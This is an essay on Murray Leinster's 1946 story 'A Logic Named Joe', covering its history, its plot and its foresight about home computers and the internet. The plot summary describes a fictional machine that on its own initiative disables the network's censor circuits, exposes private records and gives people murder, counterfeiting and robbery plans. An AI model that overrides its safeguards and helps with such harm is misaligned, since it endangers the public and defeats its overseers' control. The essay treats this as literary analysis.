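# "A Logic Named Joe": Murray Leinster's 1946 story of a machine that answers any question

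## The author, the magazine and the machines of 1946

*A Logic Named Joe* is a comic science fiction story by the American writer Will F. Jenkins (1896–1975), better known by his pen name, Murray Leinster. It appeared in the March 1946 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Leinster imagined a future in which almost every household owns a "logic", a machine with a screen and keys that serves as television, telephone and computer and draws its answers from a national network of stored facts. One logic, which the narrator later names Joe, leaves the factory with a tiny fault. Joe disables the network's filters, and logics everywhere start telling people how to do anything they ask, including commit murder. The narrator, a repairman, ends this by finding Joe and disconnecting it.

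Later readers have valued the story mainly as a forecast of the home computer and the internet. Leinster wrote it before the public had heard of any electronic computer, and he built the story's network largely from telephone, television and office equipment that his readers already knew.

### A professional writer with two names

Leinster had no formal education beyond the eighth grade. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Will F. Jenkins (1896–1975)*, he started as an office boy, later kept the books at Prudential, an insurance firm in Newark, New Jersey, and left in 1917 to write full time. Except during the two world wars, he made his living by writing from then on, and he later joked that he had "only starved twice". He published about 1,800 stories in more than 150 periodicals. Many were westerns, mysteries or love stories, and he published most of the love stories under the name Louisa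 Carter Lee. His science fiction began with "The Runaway Skyscraper" in *Argosy* magazine in 1919.

Much of that background shows in "Joe". According to Encyclopedia Virginia, mad scientists and criminal masterminds in Leinster's earlier science fiction often go on crime sprees with threatening inventions. "Joe" also has a crime spree and threatening inventions, but the inventions go to ordinary householders who ask the machine questions. The other half of the plot plays love-story material as farce, with the narrator trying to escape a dangerous old girlfriend named Laurine.

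He was also an inventor who held two patents on a front projection system for film special effects, and he sent some of his ideas to the American military. During the Second World War he was an editor in the Office of War Information, the government's news and propaganda agency, according to the archival biography *Leinster, Murray, 1896-1975*. The Computer History Museum thinks he probably had little first-hand knowledge of computers, though he may have seen press reports about people such as Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research. In July 1945 Bush published "As We May Think", an article in *The Atlantic Monthly* about a desk that would hold a person's whole library on microfilm and bring up any page on a screen.

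SF Encyclopedia's *Leinster, Murray* notes that he signed almost all his science fiction with the pen name and only a small number of magazine stories as Will Jenkins or Will F. Jenkins. "Joe" is one of the exceptions, probably because the same issue of *Astounding*, March 1946, also ran his story "Adapter" as by Murray Leinster. Magazines of the period avoided printing the same name twice on a contents page, and after the war he tended to use some form of his real name when an issue already had a Leinster story. The pen name also suited "Adapter" better, because it was a sequel to "The Ethical Equations", a Leinster story from the year before. So nothing suggests that he regarded "Joe" as more personal than his other work or wanted to keep it apart from his reputation.

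### What a computer was in 1946

The most advanced computing machine that Americans could read about in the spring of 1946 was ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School had built it for the Army to calculate firing and bombing tables, the lists of figures gunners needed to use a new artillery piece. The War Department (1946) put its cost at about $400,000 and its weight at 30 tons. It filled a room 30 feet by 50 and contained close to 18,000 vacuum tubes, compared with ten in an average radio of the time. It could add two ten-digit numbers in 1/5000 of a second.

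Using ENIAC was slow. The War Department's *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946) explains the procedure. A scientist first wrote equations for the problem, then broke them into a sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions and square roots. Someone then set the program switches, entered known values on other switches and connected the units. Data went in and results came out on punched cards. Twenty "accumulators", each with room for ten digits, held intermediate results. The first problem took two weeks, of which only two hours were electronic computing. The War Department estimated that it would have taken 100 man-years by hand.

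Its expected users were ballistics experts, weather forecasters, and manufacturers of products such as jet engines and gas turbines. Nobody proposed putting one in a living room, and it had no way to take a typed question. The War Department also stressed that the machine could not think creatively and that mathematicians would be needed more than ever.

ENIAC is very unlikely to have given Leinster the idea, because the public learned of it too late. The War Department held back its announcement until 7 p.m. on 15 February 1946 for radio and until the following morning for newspapers, though Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, dates the public announcement to 14 February. The magazine had to buy the story and typeset and print its March issue before either day, so Leinster almost certainly finished writing in 1945, when the public knew nothing about the Army's project. Ferro and Swedin (2009), in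 *Computer Fiction*, remark that the public of 1946 might have known of one electronic computer, ENIAC. That is true of somebody who bought the magazine and read the newspapers in the same month, but not of Leinster when he wrote the story.

The date may also help explain why Leinster called the machine a "logic". In 1946 a "computer" was still usually a person, often a woman, who did calculations with a desk machine. The War Department's announcement uses the word in both senses. It mentions a staff of about 200 "trained computers" who completed the firing tables, and a page later it calls ENIAC "this computer". A post on the forum Scanalyst, also titled *A Logic Named Joe*, gives the older meaning as the reason Leinster needed another name. That is plausible, but he never explains his choice. He did know the phrase "computing machine", because his narrator uses it. The narrator also once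 calls the network's ordinary business "logical-integrator service", and "logic" may be short for that.

### The logics network in normal use

The narrator, whose old girlfriend calls him Ducky, is a maintenance man for the Logics Company and used to repair televisions. He gives no date for his story, but he speaks of the twentieth century as past. He expects to retire on Social Security and plays pinochle at work.

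By his account, the logic came about almost by accident. A man named Carson invented the Carson Circuit, a switching device that can select any one of an enormous number of other circuits, in theory without limit. The Logics Company attached it to equipment already doing calculations for businesses, added a screen for speed, and found it had a new product. The company was "surprised an' pleased", and people are still finding out what logics can do.

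Leinster's household machine looks like an old television receiver with keys instead of dials. Ferro and Swedin call it the size of a breadbox. The story gives no measurements, but the machine is heavy enough that the narrator staggers when he carries one up to a flat. Hotel rooms have logics too, and a restaurant has a coin-operated "pay-logic".

Each logic connects to a "tank", a large building that stores facts and every telecast ever recorded. The tanks are linked across the country. Facts sit on "data plates", and technicians keep adding new ones as they turn up new information. Inside the tank are relays, which are electrically operated switches of the sort that telephone exchanges used in the 1940s. A request goes through in a few steps:

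1. The user punches a request on the keys in ordinary words, such as the name of a television station or "Sally Hancock's Phone".
2. The logic closes the relays in the tank that the request calls for.
3. Those relays connect the logic to a broadcast, to another person's logic or to the relevant data plates.
4. The programme, the caller's face or the answer appears on the screen.

When no single plate holds the answer, the machinery combines facts from several, which the narrator calls integrating them. Only logics close relays, so the tank is a passive store that does nothing until a logic sets it off. The narrator eventually works out from this that a logic must be behind the trouble.

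Households use the system to watch television, make video calls, and look up the weather, the winner of today's race at Hialeah, a share price, or the name of the mistress of the White House under President Garfield. It also does sums, keeps accounts, gives advice on chemistry and love, and does the children's homework. The narrator complains that the one thing it cannot do is tell a man what his wife meant by "Oh, you think so, do you?"

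Businesses depend on the tank even more. A technician there says it has done every business office's computing for years. It distributes 94 per cent of all telecast programmes, carries news, plane schedules and job openings, handles all personal calls, and records every business conversation and agreement. The narrator's list of what it has replaced includes typewriters, newspapers, reference libraries, filing clerks, secretaries, and consulting lawyers and doctors. People have forgotten how to run things any other way, so the technician refuses to switch it off.

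Two ordinary features of the network restrict what people can find out. Censor circuits block forbidden questions, and the screen shows the message "Public Policy Forbids This Service". The narrator's first reason for the blocks is that children would otherwise ask about things they are too young to know, and he adds darkly that there are other reasons. The network also restricts some material to certain people. One anthropological film, for instance, is meant for professors of anthropology and postgraduate medical students, so the system must have some way to tell kinds of viewers apart, though Leinster does not explain it.

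The second is a kind of unlisted number, a code that subscribers can have in place of their name if they do not want to be found. The tank keeps no data plates on these codes because people change them so often, usually after giving one to someone they do not want to hear from again. The narrator has a code so that customers do not pester him at home.

### Reprints and radio

*Astounding*, edited by John W. Campbell Jr., was the leading science fiction magazine of its day and sold for 25 cents. The story has seldom been hard to find since. Shasta Publishers put it under the Leinster pen name in 1950, when it included the story in his collection *Sidewise in Time*. Author Wars' *A Logic Named Joe* lists later reprints, including those in *Science-Fiction Carnival*, a humorous anthology edited by Fredric Brown and Mack Reynolds (hardback in 1953, paperback in 1957), and *Modern Masterpieces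 of Science Fiction* (1965). The story also appeared in *The Best of Murray Leinster* in 1978 and in Isaac Asimov and Martin H. Greenberg's anthology of the best stories of 1946, published in 1982. By 1984, when it was reprinted in *Machines That Think*, a collection about robots and computers, editors had begun to value it for its machine as well as its jokes. The specialist publisher NESFA Press included it in *First Contacts* in 1998, and Baen Books made it the title story of a Leinster collection in 2005.

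NBC broadcast a half-hour version on 1 July 1950 on *Dimension X*, a radio series that dramatised science fiction stories. The Old Time Radio Researchers' episode log, OTRR's *Dimension X*, lists "Joe" as number 13, on that date. Some sources give 1 June instead, but that was a Thursday, and the series aired on Saturdays at that point, with other stories on 27 May and 3 June.

The recording is better evidence. Jonathan Sherwood's introduction to the episode, *Dimension X*, explains that it started 30 seconds late because the NBC newsroom broke in to report American troops moving into Korea. Most copies include the bulletin. According to Tangent Online's *Dimension X* (2014), a news flash about the North Korean invasion had interrupted the previous week's episode, "Destination Moon". The Korean War began only in the last week of June, so a broadcast on 1 June could not have carried news of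 American troops in it.

NBC returned to the story in 1955 on *X Minus One*, the successor series, which reused many of the *Dimension X* scripts.

Sherwood finds the 1950 radio version fairly close to the original. The blog post *Friday's Favorite OTR* (2014) mentions that the producers set the story in 1974, whereas Leinster had left the year open. They also changed the ending. In print, the narrator keeps Joe in his cellar, switched off but intact. He thinks about taking an axe to it, and about turning it on just long enough to ask how an old man can avoid staying old. The last sentence breaks off at "maybe—". According to the Scanalyst post, the radio script replaces this with a tidy conclusion, so listeners were not left wondering whether he would plug the machine back in.

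## How Joe goes wrong and how he is stopped

The story's events take three days in August. Joe comes off the assembly line on the 3rd and goes into a family's flat late that Saturday night. He runs for several hours on Sunday and again on Monday, and the narrator disconnects him that afternoon. Almost everything the reader learns about Joe comes from the narrator, who pieced the events together later and believes nobody else knows the cause even now. Joe never explains himself, so his motives are the narrator's guesses, some of which Leinster marks with phrases like "I picture" and "I think".

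### A fault too small to measure

The fault is a tiny error in the dimensions of some part. Precision gauges cannot detect it, and the accident that caused it is so improbable that it has happened only once. The narrator says the error made Joe "a individual" but has no idea how. Joe passes the regular factory tests. The narrator suggests that he may not yet have known he was different, or may have worked out that the company would scrap him if he showed it. The rest of the plot gives little support to the second explanation, since Joe later gives his own address to a stranger who asks for it.

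The company installs Joe in the home of Thaddeus Korlanovitch, at 119 East Seventh Street. Around noon on Sunday, the parents drag their children away from the screen for a drive. They come back for the lunch they forgot, find one child punching for last week's Kiddie Shows, drag the child out again, and leave Joe switched on. For the next two hours he is alone with access to every recorded fact in the country, and the narrator thinks he spent that time exploring the tank.

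According to the narrator, Joe only wants to "work right". He has no malice, unlike the robots in stories that decide the human race is inefficient and replace it with machines. A logic works by answering requests, and Joe discovers that logics could do many things nobody has thought to request, so he arranges for people to request them.

Every logic can reach the circuits in the tank, but an ordinary logic closes relays there only when somebody punches a request. Joe closes them without being asked, and sets up a pattern of relays that gives all the other logics a new service to offer. The Computer History Museum describes the fault as a simple malfunction that lets Joe get into circuits and optimise his own operations, which is slightly off because every other logic has the same access. Joe also blocks the censor circuits, because they hamper the service he thinks logics should give humanity.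 The story has no character like the "(insufferably) clever youth" whom the Scanalyst post credits with subverting the censorship. The nearest is a boy of fourteen who asks how to make money, and he gets his answer only because Joe has already blocked the censor circuits.

At about two o'clock, logics start showing an advertisement when people use them. It announces that logics now give "not only consultive but directive service", meaning that they will tell people what to do to get what they want, as well as supply information. The advertisement tells people to ask their logic if they want to do something and don't know how. The phone call or programme then comes through after what the narrator calls an expectant pause.

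The other logics are working properly. They give these answers because Joe is controlling the tank, which he can do while showing cartoons to the Korlanovitch children. The family gets home at seven. Once the children are in bed, their father notices the screen flickering from subject to subject, decides he has had enough excitement for one day, and turns Joe off. The advertisements vanish from screens everywhere. On Monday morning the children turn him on again and the service comes back, but nobody connects its disappearance or return with a set in a second-floor flat.

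### The wife-poisoning answer

The first people in the story to try the service are the narrator's colleagues in the Maintenance Department, who are playing pinochle. One of them goes to call his wife, sees the advertisement, and comes back expecting a lot of complaints. He gives the example of a man who asks how to get rid of his wife and has the question blocked by the censor circuits. Another player jokingly tells him to punch in the question and see, and they all expect it to be blocked.

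He punches "How can I get rid of my wife?" The screen stays blank for half a second and then displays a question about whether she is blonde or brunette. He punches "Blonde", and after another short pause the instructions appear. Green shoe polish contains a chemical, invented by Leinster, that kills blonde women but does not harm brunettes or men. The husband should take home a frozen meal that includes dried-pea soup and colour the soup with the polish so that it passes for green-pea soup. The answer ends with assurances that no court can convict him of murder and that people probably will not suspect him.

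His question could have been about divorce, and he meant it as a joke, but the logic checks neither possibility. It asks only for his wife's hair colour, which it needs just to pick a method. With the censor circuits out of action, nothing else in the network checks why a person wants to know something. The promise about the courts is extra help that he didn't request.

The method is also new. According to the text on the screen, no human experiment has revealed the poison's effect, and the discovery is "a product of logics service". Nobody had ever put this murder method on a data plate. Logics could always combine facts from several plates, and Joe's service combines far more of them, presumably including what goes into shoe polish and what happens to different people who swallow it. Each fact could be stored in the tank for years without doing any harm by itself.

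Nobody in the room tests or doubts the answer. The narrator reasons that a logic can no more make a mistake than any other computing machine. The rest of the story supports him, because the instructions work whenever he reports that somebody followed them. He also comes to think that the poisoning plan differs only in degree from the cube roots and bank balances people had been getting from their logics all along, since each is the answer to a question. He thinks the trouble is that there are now "too many answers being given to too many questions".

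He calls the tank at once to have the technicians check the censor circuits. He thinks he has caught the problem just in time, but other people all over town are already reading the advertisement.

### What else people ask for

Some of them do very well out of it. A drunk on Monroe Avenue asks how to keep his wife from finding out that he has been drinking. His logic recommends a brand of hair shampoo, one teaspoonful for each jigger of hundred-proof liquor. He is sober five minutes later, patents the recipe as "SOBUH, The Drink that Makes Happy Homes!" and gets rich. A researcher at Mid-Western Electric learns how to make a vacuum tube that needs no heated filament, which a team there has spent thirty years looking for. In the Fourth Ward a logic explains how to serve left-over soup attractively. Another man asks for perpetual motion, and his logic designs tiny wheels that turn by Brownian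 movement, the random jostling of small particles in a liquid or gas, although real physics rules such a machine out. Somebody else learns how to turn one metal into another, but the process takes so much power that only making radium is profitable.

Criminals also get the answers they want. The fourteen-year-old, whose father will not give him money, asks how to make a lot of it fast and receives plans for the best counterfeiting device known to science. He spends two thousand credits before the police catch him three days later. They can tell his notes from real ones only because he tinkered with a printer that already worked. Someone on Mason Street asks how to dispose of a torso in the cellar. In the 24 hours after the service begins, there are 54 more robberies than usual, all perfectly planned, and the police never work out how the thieves did some of them. Joe is off overnight, but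 thieves who already have their plans can still use them. For a couple of years afterwards, the police keep finding improved jimmies and keys that open any known lock.

Some people get criminal answers without meaning to commit a crime. A bank president asks as a joke how to rob his own bank, gets a short and excellent plan, and shouts for the police. A boy asks how to find buried treasure. His logic tells him how to build a machine that, as far as anyone can guess, reaches through extra dimensions, and people catch him happily carrying home the gold reserve of the Hanoverian Bank and Trust Company. The boy wanted an adventure, but he didn't specify that the treasure shouldn't belong to someone else, so a bank's gold fit his request well enough.

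The service also answers questions that families had avoided. Children and teenagers learn about sex. A wife asks "How can I tell if Oswald is true to me?" and gets an answer, and the narrator leaves the listener to imagine how many couples quarreled that night. A woman in the suburbs learns how to make sure her husband never cheats again. The narrator does not give the method, but he mentions the case while worrying about murder.

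The requests that frighten him most, apart from anything Laurine might ask, come from people with plans for everybody else. One man wants to introduce his own system of social organisation at once. He doesn't ask whether it is the best system or whether it would work, and the logic tells him how to start it. A group of serious thinkers wants humanity to leave the cities and live in the woods, and it nearly gets its answer. The "Superior Man gang" is quietly asking what weapons would let Superior Men take over.

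A retired preacher of seventy asks how to cure the human race of concupiscence, or sexual desire. His logic tells him to build a sort of broadcasting station that sends out a certain pattern of waves. Other people learn of the plan only when he starts asking for money to build it. The narrator says it was lucky that he never thought to ask his logic how to pay for it. The danger in this group is that one person could impose his wishes on everyone else. Unlike a poisoner, who needs access to his victim's soup, the preacher could have changed every human being by throwing a switch.

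### Laurine's question and everyone's records

On Monday Joe meets a question he cannot answer. It comes from Laurine, the narrator's old girlfriend, who has had four husbands and was acquitted after shooting one of them. Newly arrived in town, she sees the advertisement on the logic in her hotel room and asks, "How can I find Ducky?", her name for the narrator. The logic asks for another name and she gives his real one, but his logic has an unlisted code. The screen tells her to leave her logic on and wait for a call back, so she takes a nap.

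Joe has no record of which logic belongs to Ducky, the narrator, so he begins asking people who they are when they use their own machines. Their logics show a new message, "Service question: What is your name?" Sooner or later Ducky will use a logic and identify himself.

The narrator's wife gets the question while trying to call the butcher. She punches her name, and the screen shows a "Secretarial Service Demonstration". It lists her age, colouring and address, what she owes at every store, her husband's weekly pay and his three arrests, two of them for traffic offences. It also shows that she once left him for three weeks and had her address changed to her parents' home. The message then offers to keep her accounts, take her messages and find people for her, and her call to the butcher goes through.

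Joe could have found Ducky from a name alone, without any of this. The narrator says only that Laurine's question gave Joe an idea. Joe probably saw another useful service in it and began advertising that too.

The narrator assures his wife that the network must be giving out such information only to the logic in a person's own home. But she has already looked up other people and learned that the woman next door, who claims to be thirty, is forty-two and has been married three times. She has also learned that a Mrs Hudson has had her husband arrested four times for failing to support her and once for beating her. The narrator's wife is desperate for him to stop the service before somebody looks her up, and she rings off to see what it has on "that hussy across the street".

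When the narrator tries to reach the tank, he gets the same question and punches in his own name out of curiosity. The screen asks whether anyone ever called him Ducky. He says yes, and it shows him Laurine, asleep on the hotel bed and wearing very little. She wakes up delighted. He gets off the line, tries the tank again and gives the name of the old stock clerk in his department. The network accepts the name without checking it, shows him the clerk's surprisingly lively past and an unclaimed deposit of 280 credits, and then connects him.

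### Why the technicians keep the tank running

The technician who answers calls the loss of everyone's privacy "a very light matter". His team has just managed to cut off all the data plates with information on high explosives, and is trying to shut off "by main force" the relays to any plates that might conceivably help with murder. Requests for help with counterfeiting are rising by the minute. Other circuits are moving money from bank to bank for people who asked how to get a large balance in a hurry. He hopes people will stay busy spying on one another long enough for him to stop the transfers before everyone else is bankrupt.

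He works topic by topic because he does not know what is causing the trouble. With the censor circuits out of action, he cannot stop a forbidden question at the screen, so he has to remove the facts behind the answer. That may work for explosives, where the dangerous information sits on plates he can identify, but it is close to hopeless for murder. The pea-soup plan came from facts about shoe polish and poisons, and nobody could have identified those plates beforehand as instructions for killing a wife. To block every such plan, he would have to cut off much of what people use the tank for, and he would still be guessing which facts were dangerous.

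The narrator tells the technician to shut down the whole tank. The technician refuses because too much depends on it, saying "Logics *are* civilization!" After thinking it over, the narrator agrees. He compares giving up logics to cavemen giving up fire, or the nineteenth century giving up steam.

Neither man is calm. The technician admits that he is getting hysterical, partly because his wife may find out he earns thirty credits a week more than he told her. But he is right that shutting down the tank would stop nearly everything else along with the murders and robberies. He never considers switching off one logic, because he has no reason to think that one logic is responsible.

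### A true answer from a pay-logic

Laurine calls again. She wants to get married, and when the narrator says he already is, she offers to talk to his wife. He ends the call and flees in a company car, planning to collect his family and hide. The car has a spare logic in the back. He considers asking the new service how to escape from her, but he expects it would give him a foolproof way to kill her, and he only wants peace.

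Driving around, the narrator complains to himself that the world had been playing happily until "a guy named Joe" came along and squashed everyone's mud pies. Joe is only a figure of speech, but the idea of a single culprit sets him thinking. He reasons that a logic must be responsible, because only logics can close relays in the tank and no human could have worked out patterns complicated enough to run the new service.

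He stops at a restaurant, puts a coin in the pay-logic, and asks three questions:

1. Could somebody modify a logic to help with long-term planning that is beyond human brains? The answer is "Definitely yes."
2. How big would the change be? It would be microscopically slight, and only an accident that has happened once can produce it.
3. How can one get hold of that accident, to do "this highly necessary work"? The screen gives him the Korlanovitch address.

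The narrator words his questions as though he wanted to put the machine to work, and never mentions turning it off. He sweats while he waits for the last answer, afraid that whatever is behind the service will become suspicious. But he is counting on logics being unable to lie, and the answer is true. Joe has spent two days making sure that people get accurate answers whatever they ask and whatever they mean to do with them, and the narrator gets one too. Nothing in the scene suggests that Joe considers the danger to himself, so the narrator may owe his success less to clever wording than he thinks.

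The rest is like an ordinary service call, except that he lies to the child at the door, saying an inspection record shows the family's logic is about to break down. He finds the children watching a film of a fertility dance that the censor circuits would normally have blocked. He connects the spare logic and disconnects Joe. When he calls Maintenance as a test, no advertisement appears.

### Joe in the cellar

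The narrator tells the company that he fell down some steps, that the old logic is smashed, and that he left it for the dustman. The company makes him pay for it, and he thinks the price is low. If he handed Joe in, even damaged, inspectors would salvage the parts that seemed good, and the faulty one might end up in another logic. So he takes Joe home and puts him in the cellar.

That explains why the narrator keeps Joe from the company, but not why he keeps him in one piece. He says he will not risk turning Joe on while Laurine is alive, and he mentions all the people who want to kill somebody or change the world to suit themselves. At the start of his story he rather hopes he will eventually take an axe to Joe, but by the end he wonders whether someone could tame Joe and get him to work "just reasonable". Joe could easily make him a couple of million dollars. The narrator is sure that the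 secret of not staying old could not be made public, because the old have to make room for children, but he is thinking of learning it himself.

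## How well the story foresaw the internet

When Isaac Asimov reprinted the story in 1982, he told readers that if they just changed "logics" to "home computers" and adjusted a few other words, they would swear its author "had some sort of pipeline into the 1980's". Truesdale (2007), in *The Oddball, the Whacky, and the Prophetic in Short SF*, quotes the passage and wonders what Asimov would have written 25 years later. In 1982 people were buying home computers, but few outside universities and the military had used the internet, so Asimov was mainly praising the story's foresight about home computers.

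Later admirers also credited Leinster with predicting the network. Truesdale calls the story one of the greatest predictive short stories in science fiction and says that logics are personal computers "down to every detail". In *The 1946 Story That Predicted How Crazy the Internet Could Get*, Charlie Jane Anders (2016) quotes the journalist Shaun Nichols, who pointed out that Leinster predicted the home computer market nearly a decade before Steve Jobs was born. The Computer History Museum is most impressed by Leinster's understanding of how people behave with machines.

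Steven H Silver, who runs a Leinster tribute site, was less enthusiastic in his review of the 2005 Baen collection. He wrote that without the internet forecast, people would see "Joe" as a dated but enjoyable story rather than an important one. He considers its society dated because women have not yet sought political and economic equality. The narrator jokes, for example, that logics "don't work good on women", only "on things that make sense".

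### What matches

The household machine is Leinster's most accurate prediction. He put a screen and keys in nearly every home when very few real homes had even a television. The Korlanovitch child who punches for last week's Kiddie Shows is using what broadcasters now call catch-up television. The story also has video calls, share prices and weather reports on request. Its repairman swaps a faulty machine for a spare and mends the faulty one back at the shop, a practice the hypertext researcher Mark Bernstein (2010) counts among the things Leinster got right.

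Leinster's users also ask for things in ordinary words, and a logic combines facts from several places into one reply, sometimes after asking a question of its own. This is closer to an AI chatbot than to a search engine, which later readers have usually compared it to. The early search engines of the 1990s matched keywords and returned a list of pages that other people had written.

The facts are stored far from the user, as they are on the internet. Leinster is less clear about whether the computing happens in the home or in the tank. Bernstein credits him with foreseeing powerful machines at home and large but fairly simple stores elsewhere, and the narrator describes logics as integrating the facts, which fits that reading. But the technician says the tank does "all the computin'" for every business office.

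The censor circuits have real counterparts. The Computer History Museum notes that software to shield children is nearly as old as the World Wide Web, and that several countries block websites. Leinster's filters are more like the blocking by countries. Families don't choose or install them, and the refusal message gives public policy as the reason. They also stop adults from asking about crime.

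The story also matches the internet in two less welcome ways. During Joe's second day, anyone who enters a neighbour's name can read about her marriages and her real age, much as people now pay websites to look up strangers. By the time something goes wrong, nobody can do without the network. SF Encyclopedia's *Internet* (2025) singles out that dependence, quoting the technician's speech about a civilisation that people have forgotten how to run.

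Admirers have also credited Leinster with things he didn't write. SF Encyclopedia lists online shopping and video conferencing among his predictions. Logics report special sales, and the narrator's wife tries to call the butcher, but nobody in the story buys anything through the screen itself, and every call is between two people. *Failing to predict at all things like home computers*, an exchange on an online forum, opens with a claim that he predicted voice interfaces. The narrator sometimes writes that a user "says" something to a logic, but he uses the word loosely, and people almost always punch keys. Bernstein thinks Leinster foresaw adults becoming hysterical over what their children look up, but the only adult in the story who catches children watching something unsuitable is the narrator, and his reaction is to blush.

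Robert Wilfred Franson (2001) gives the longest list of predictions, counting 21, from keyboards to coin-operated access in restaurants. Most are fair, but a few depend on modern vocabulary. For example, he includes customisable software and a way for a desktop computer to "infect" the central software, but there is no software in Leinster's story. Joe changes which relays are closed, which has a similar effect on the other logics but is a different idea of how a machine works.

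### What he got wrong

Relays were a poor choice because, as the Computer History Museum points out, they could not have done this work at great speed or without great cost. The museum views the data plates more favorably, comparing them to the disk platters IBM introduced in the 1950s, but Leinster says so little about the plates that the comparison is hard to test.

The story was further off with the Carson Circuit, which is essentially an improved telephone exchange that connects a logic directly to whatever its user asks for. The internet instead cuts a message into small packets, each carrying its destination address, and passes them from machine to machine until the receiving computer reassembles them. Packets from the same message can take different routes, so no central exchange has to set up the connection.

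The museum similarly objects that the tank is a single machine to which everything connects, whereas the nodes of the Arpanet, the 1969 research network from which the internet grew, were all interconnected. This is a little unfair to Leinster, who has tanks all over the country "hooked in" with one another, much like the large data centres that now hold much of what people use online. But the museum is right about control, since no single machine has the power over the internet that one logic has in the story. From a second-floor flat, that logic can change what appears on every screen in town, and switching it off changes them all back.

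Leinster also imagined a network with no false information on it, and the plot depends on this. If logics were sometimes wrong, the men in Maintenance could have dismissed the shoe-polish recipe, and the narrator could not have trusted the address that led him to Joe. This is the part of the story least like today's internet, which carries false information, and today's chatbots, which can invent references.

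Leinster gave far more thought to what people would ask a network than to what they would put on it. In the story, only technicians put facts on data plates. Ordinary people watch, call, ask questions and look each other up, but they don't write anything for strangers to read. The story therefore has no counterpart to discussion forums, personal websites or social media, and no rumours or junk mail.

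Leinster also failed to foresee portable machines. Nobody in "Joe" carries one, and when the narrator is out in his car, he has to find a restaurant with a pay-logic before he can ask anything. A questioner in Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Steven Silver and Billee Stallings* (2022) nonetheless credits Leinster with devices resembling smartphones.

### Forecast or lucky guess

Leinster may not have meant any of this as a forecast. The Computer History Museum lists the story under "lucky guesses" and argues that few writers were trying to predict anything, and that they were mostly telling stories about old themes, such as depending on tools and losing control of them. Vegoda (2015), in *Fiction->History*, a post to a mailing list on internet history, suspects that most science fiction writers are commenting on the society they live in. He was not discussing Leinster, but the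 description suits a story full of nagging wives, pinochle and an old flame in a hotel room. Even Truesdale begins his column by saying that science fiction writers never consciously set out to predict, and that they tried out many ideas, a few of which proved right.

Leinster's daughter Billee Stallings disagrees. "He knew he was predicting the future," she told the Science Fiction Book Club. She knew him well and co-wrote a book about his life, but she was speaking 76 years after the story came out and did not quote anything he had said about it. The text gives mixed evidence. Leinster worked out the network's ordinary uses with some care, down to unlisted codes and the trouble they save, but he described the shampoo that cures drunkenness and the tiny perpetual-motion wheels in the same tone, and he presumably did not expect those to become real.

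Hindsight is a more serious problem. In the forum exchange, one participant objects that pulp magazines published so much and such varied science fiction that somebody could find a plausible match for almost any later invention. Leinster himself wrote an enormous amount, and nobody keeps a list of the machines he imagined that were never built. Another participant replies that respectable predictions are even more common, so a match may not mean much in either case.

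I expect this objection would work well against a story that got one gadget right by luck, but Leinster put a household terminal, a shared store of facts, filters, personal records and economic dependence into one system, and showed how each affected the others. Few of his contemporaries came close. John Day, in the same mailing-list discussion as Vegoda, remarks that the galactic empire of Asimov's *Foundation* stories, which *Astounding* was publishing in the same decade, has almost no computers. But the features of "Joe" are not independent guesses, because once a writer has joined a television to a telephone and a library, the weather report, the video call and the recorded programme follow without much further foresight. A count like Franson's 21 therefore makes the forecast look more improbable than it was.

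### Earlier imagined networks

Mark Twain imagined people connected through machines decades before Leinster did. Open Culture's *Mark Twain Predicts the Internet in 1898* (2026) bases its claim on his short story *From The 'London Times' of 1904*, which features a device called the telelectroscope. The device is connected to the telephone systems of the whole world. It makes "the daily doings of the globe" visible to everybody and lets people far apart talk about what they see. A man condemned for murder is given one to pass the time, and by chance it shows his supposed victim alive in a crowd in Peking. Twain's network is bigger than Leinster's, since it covers the globe, but it shows only what is happening at the moment and stores no facts, so it cannot answer questions.

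E. M. Forster went further in "The Machine Stops", published in November 1909. His characters live alone in underground rooms and deal with one another through a machine that carries sound and pictures. The Los Angeles Times' *A great author foresaw our discontent with the 'Internet of Things'* (2015) quotes his description of their buttons, which call for food, music, clothing and literature, and a son's complaint to his mother that he sees "something like you" on the machine's plate but does not see her. Forster's people depend on their machine even more than Leinster's do, and when it fails they die. The mother also lectures over the machine to people in their own rooms, which nobody does on a logic, so Forster had ordinary users supplying some of the material.

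The desk Vannevar Bush described in his 1945 essay has almost the opposite strengths to Leinster's machine. It stands alone, and its owner fills it with microfilm instead of calling up facts from a distant store. But the owner can add notes, link documents into a trail on a subject, and copy the trail for a friend to use in another desk. Those trails are a precursor of the links between web pages, which Leinster's story lacks. Leinster gave his machine to everybody, while Bush was thinking of scholars and other professionals.

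Bernstein also names H. G. Wells and Emanuel Goldberg. Wells wanted a foundation to manage a microfilm encyclopedia of the world's knowledge, and tried hard to fund one before the war. Goldberg did important earlier work that Bush knew about but did not credit. Bernstein still considers Leinster's story the really astonishing prediction, ahead of Bush's essay, because it put the machine in every home and foresaw what families would ask it.

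Leinster may have known some of these works. When asked about Forster, Stallings said "I would think not", because her father paid little attention to other people's fiction except to see what was selling. He would have gone to the science instead. This makes Bush the most likely source. His essay appeared shortly before the story, but nobody has produced evidence that Leinster read it.

### Whether engineers took anything from it

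Ferro and Swedin looked for a direct influence of the story on the development of computing and found none. The Computer History Museum says direct influences of science fiction on technology are difficult to find, and that it is much easier to find people who first fell in love with science through fiction.

According to SF Encyclopedia, Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, has named Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" as one of the sources of his idea. In that story, from the mid-1960s, the world's telephone network becomes so well connected that it produces an artificial mind. SF Encyclopedia also says that William Gibson's picture of cyberspace in his 1980s novels influenced many network designers. Neither writer described everyday use of the internet as closely as Leinster did, so accuracy evidently had little to do with which stories engineers remembered.

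By contrast, Douglas Engelbart and Ted Nelson, two pioneers of linked text on computers, both acknowledged a debt to Bush's essay. Bernstein also offers a political reason for its fame. Research on linked text flourished during the Reagan presidency, when its roots in the counterculture had become slightly embarrassing, and Bush, who had run military research, was a safe, respectable predecessor. That may explain why researchers preferred him to Wells. A political explanation seems less necessary for Leinster, who had written a comic story for a 25-cent magazine and given no instructions for building anything.

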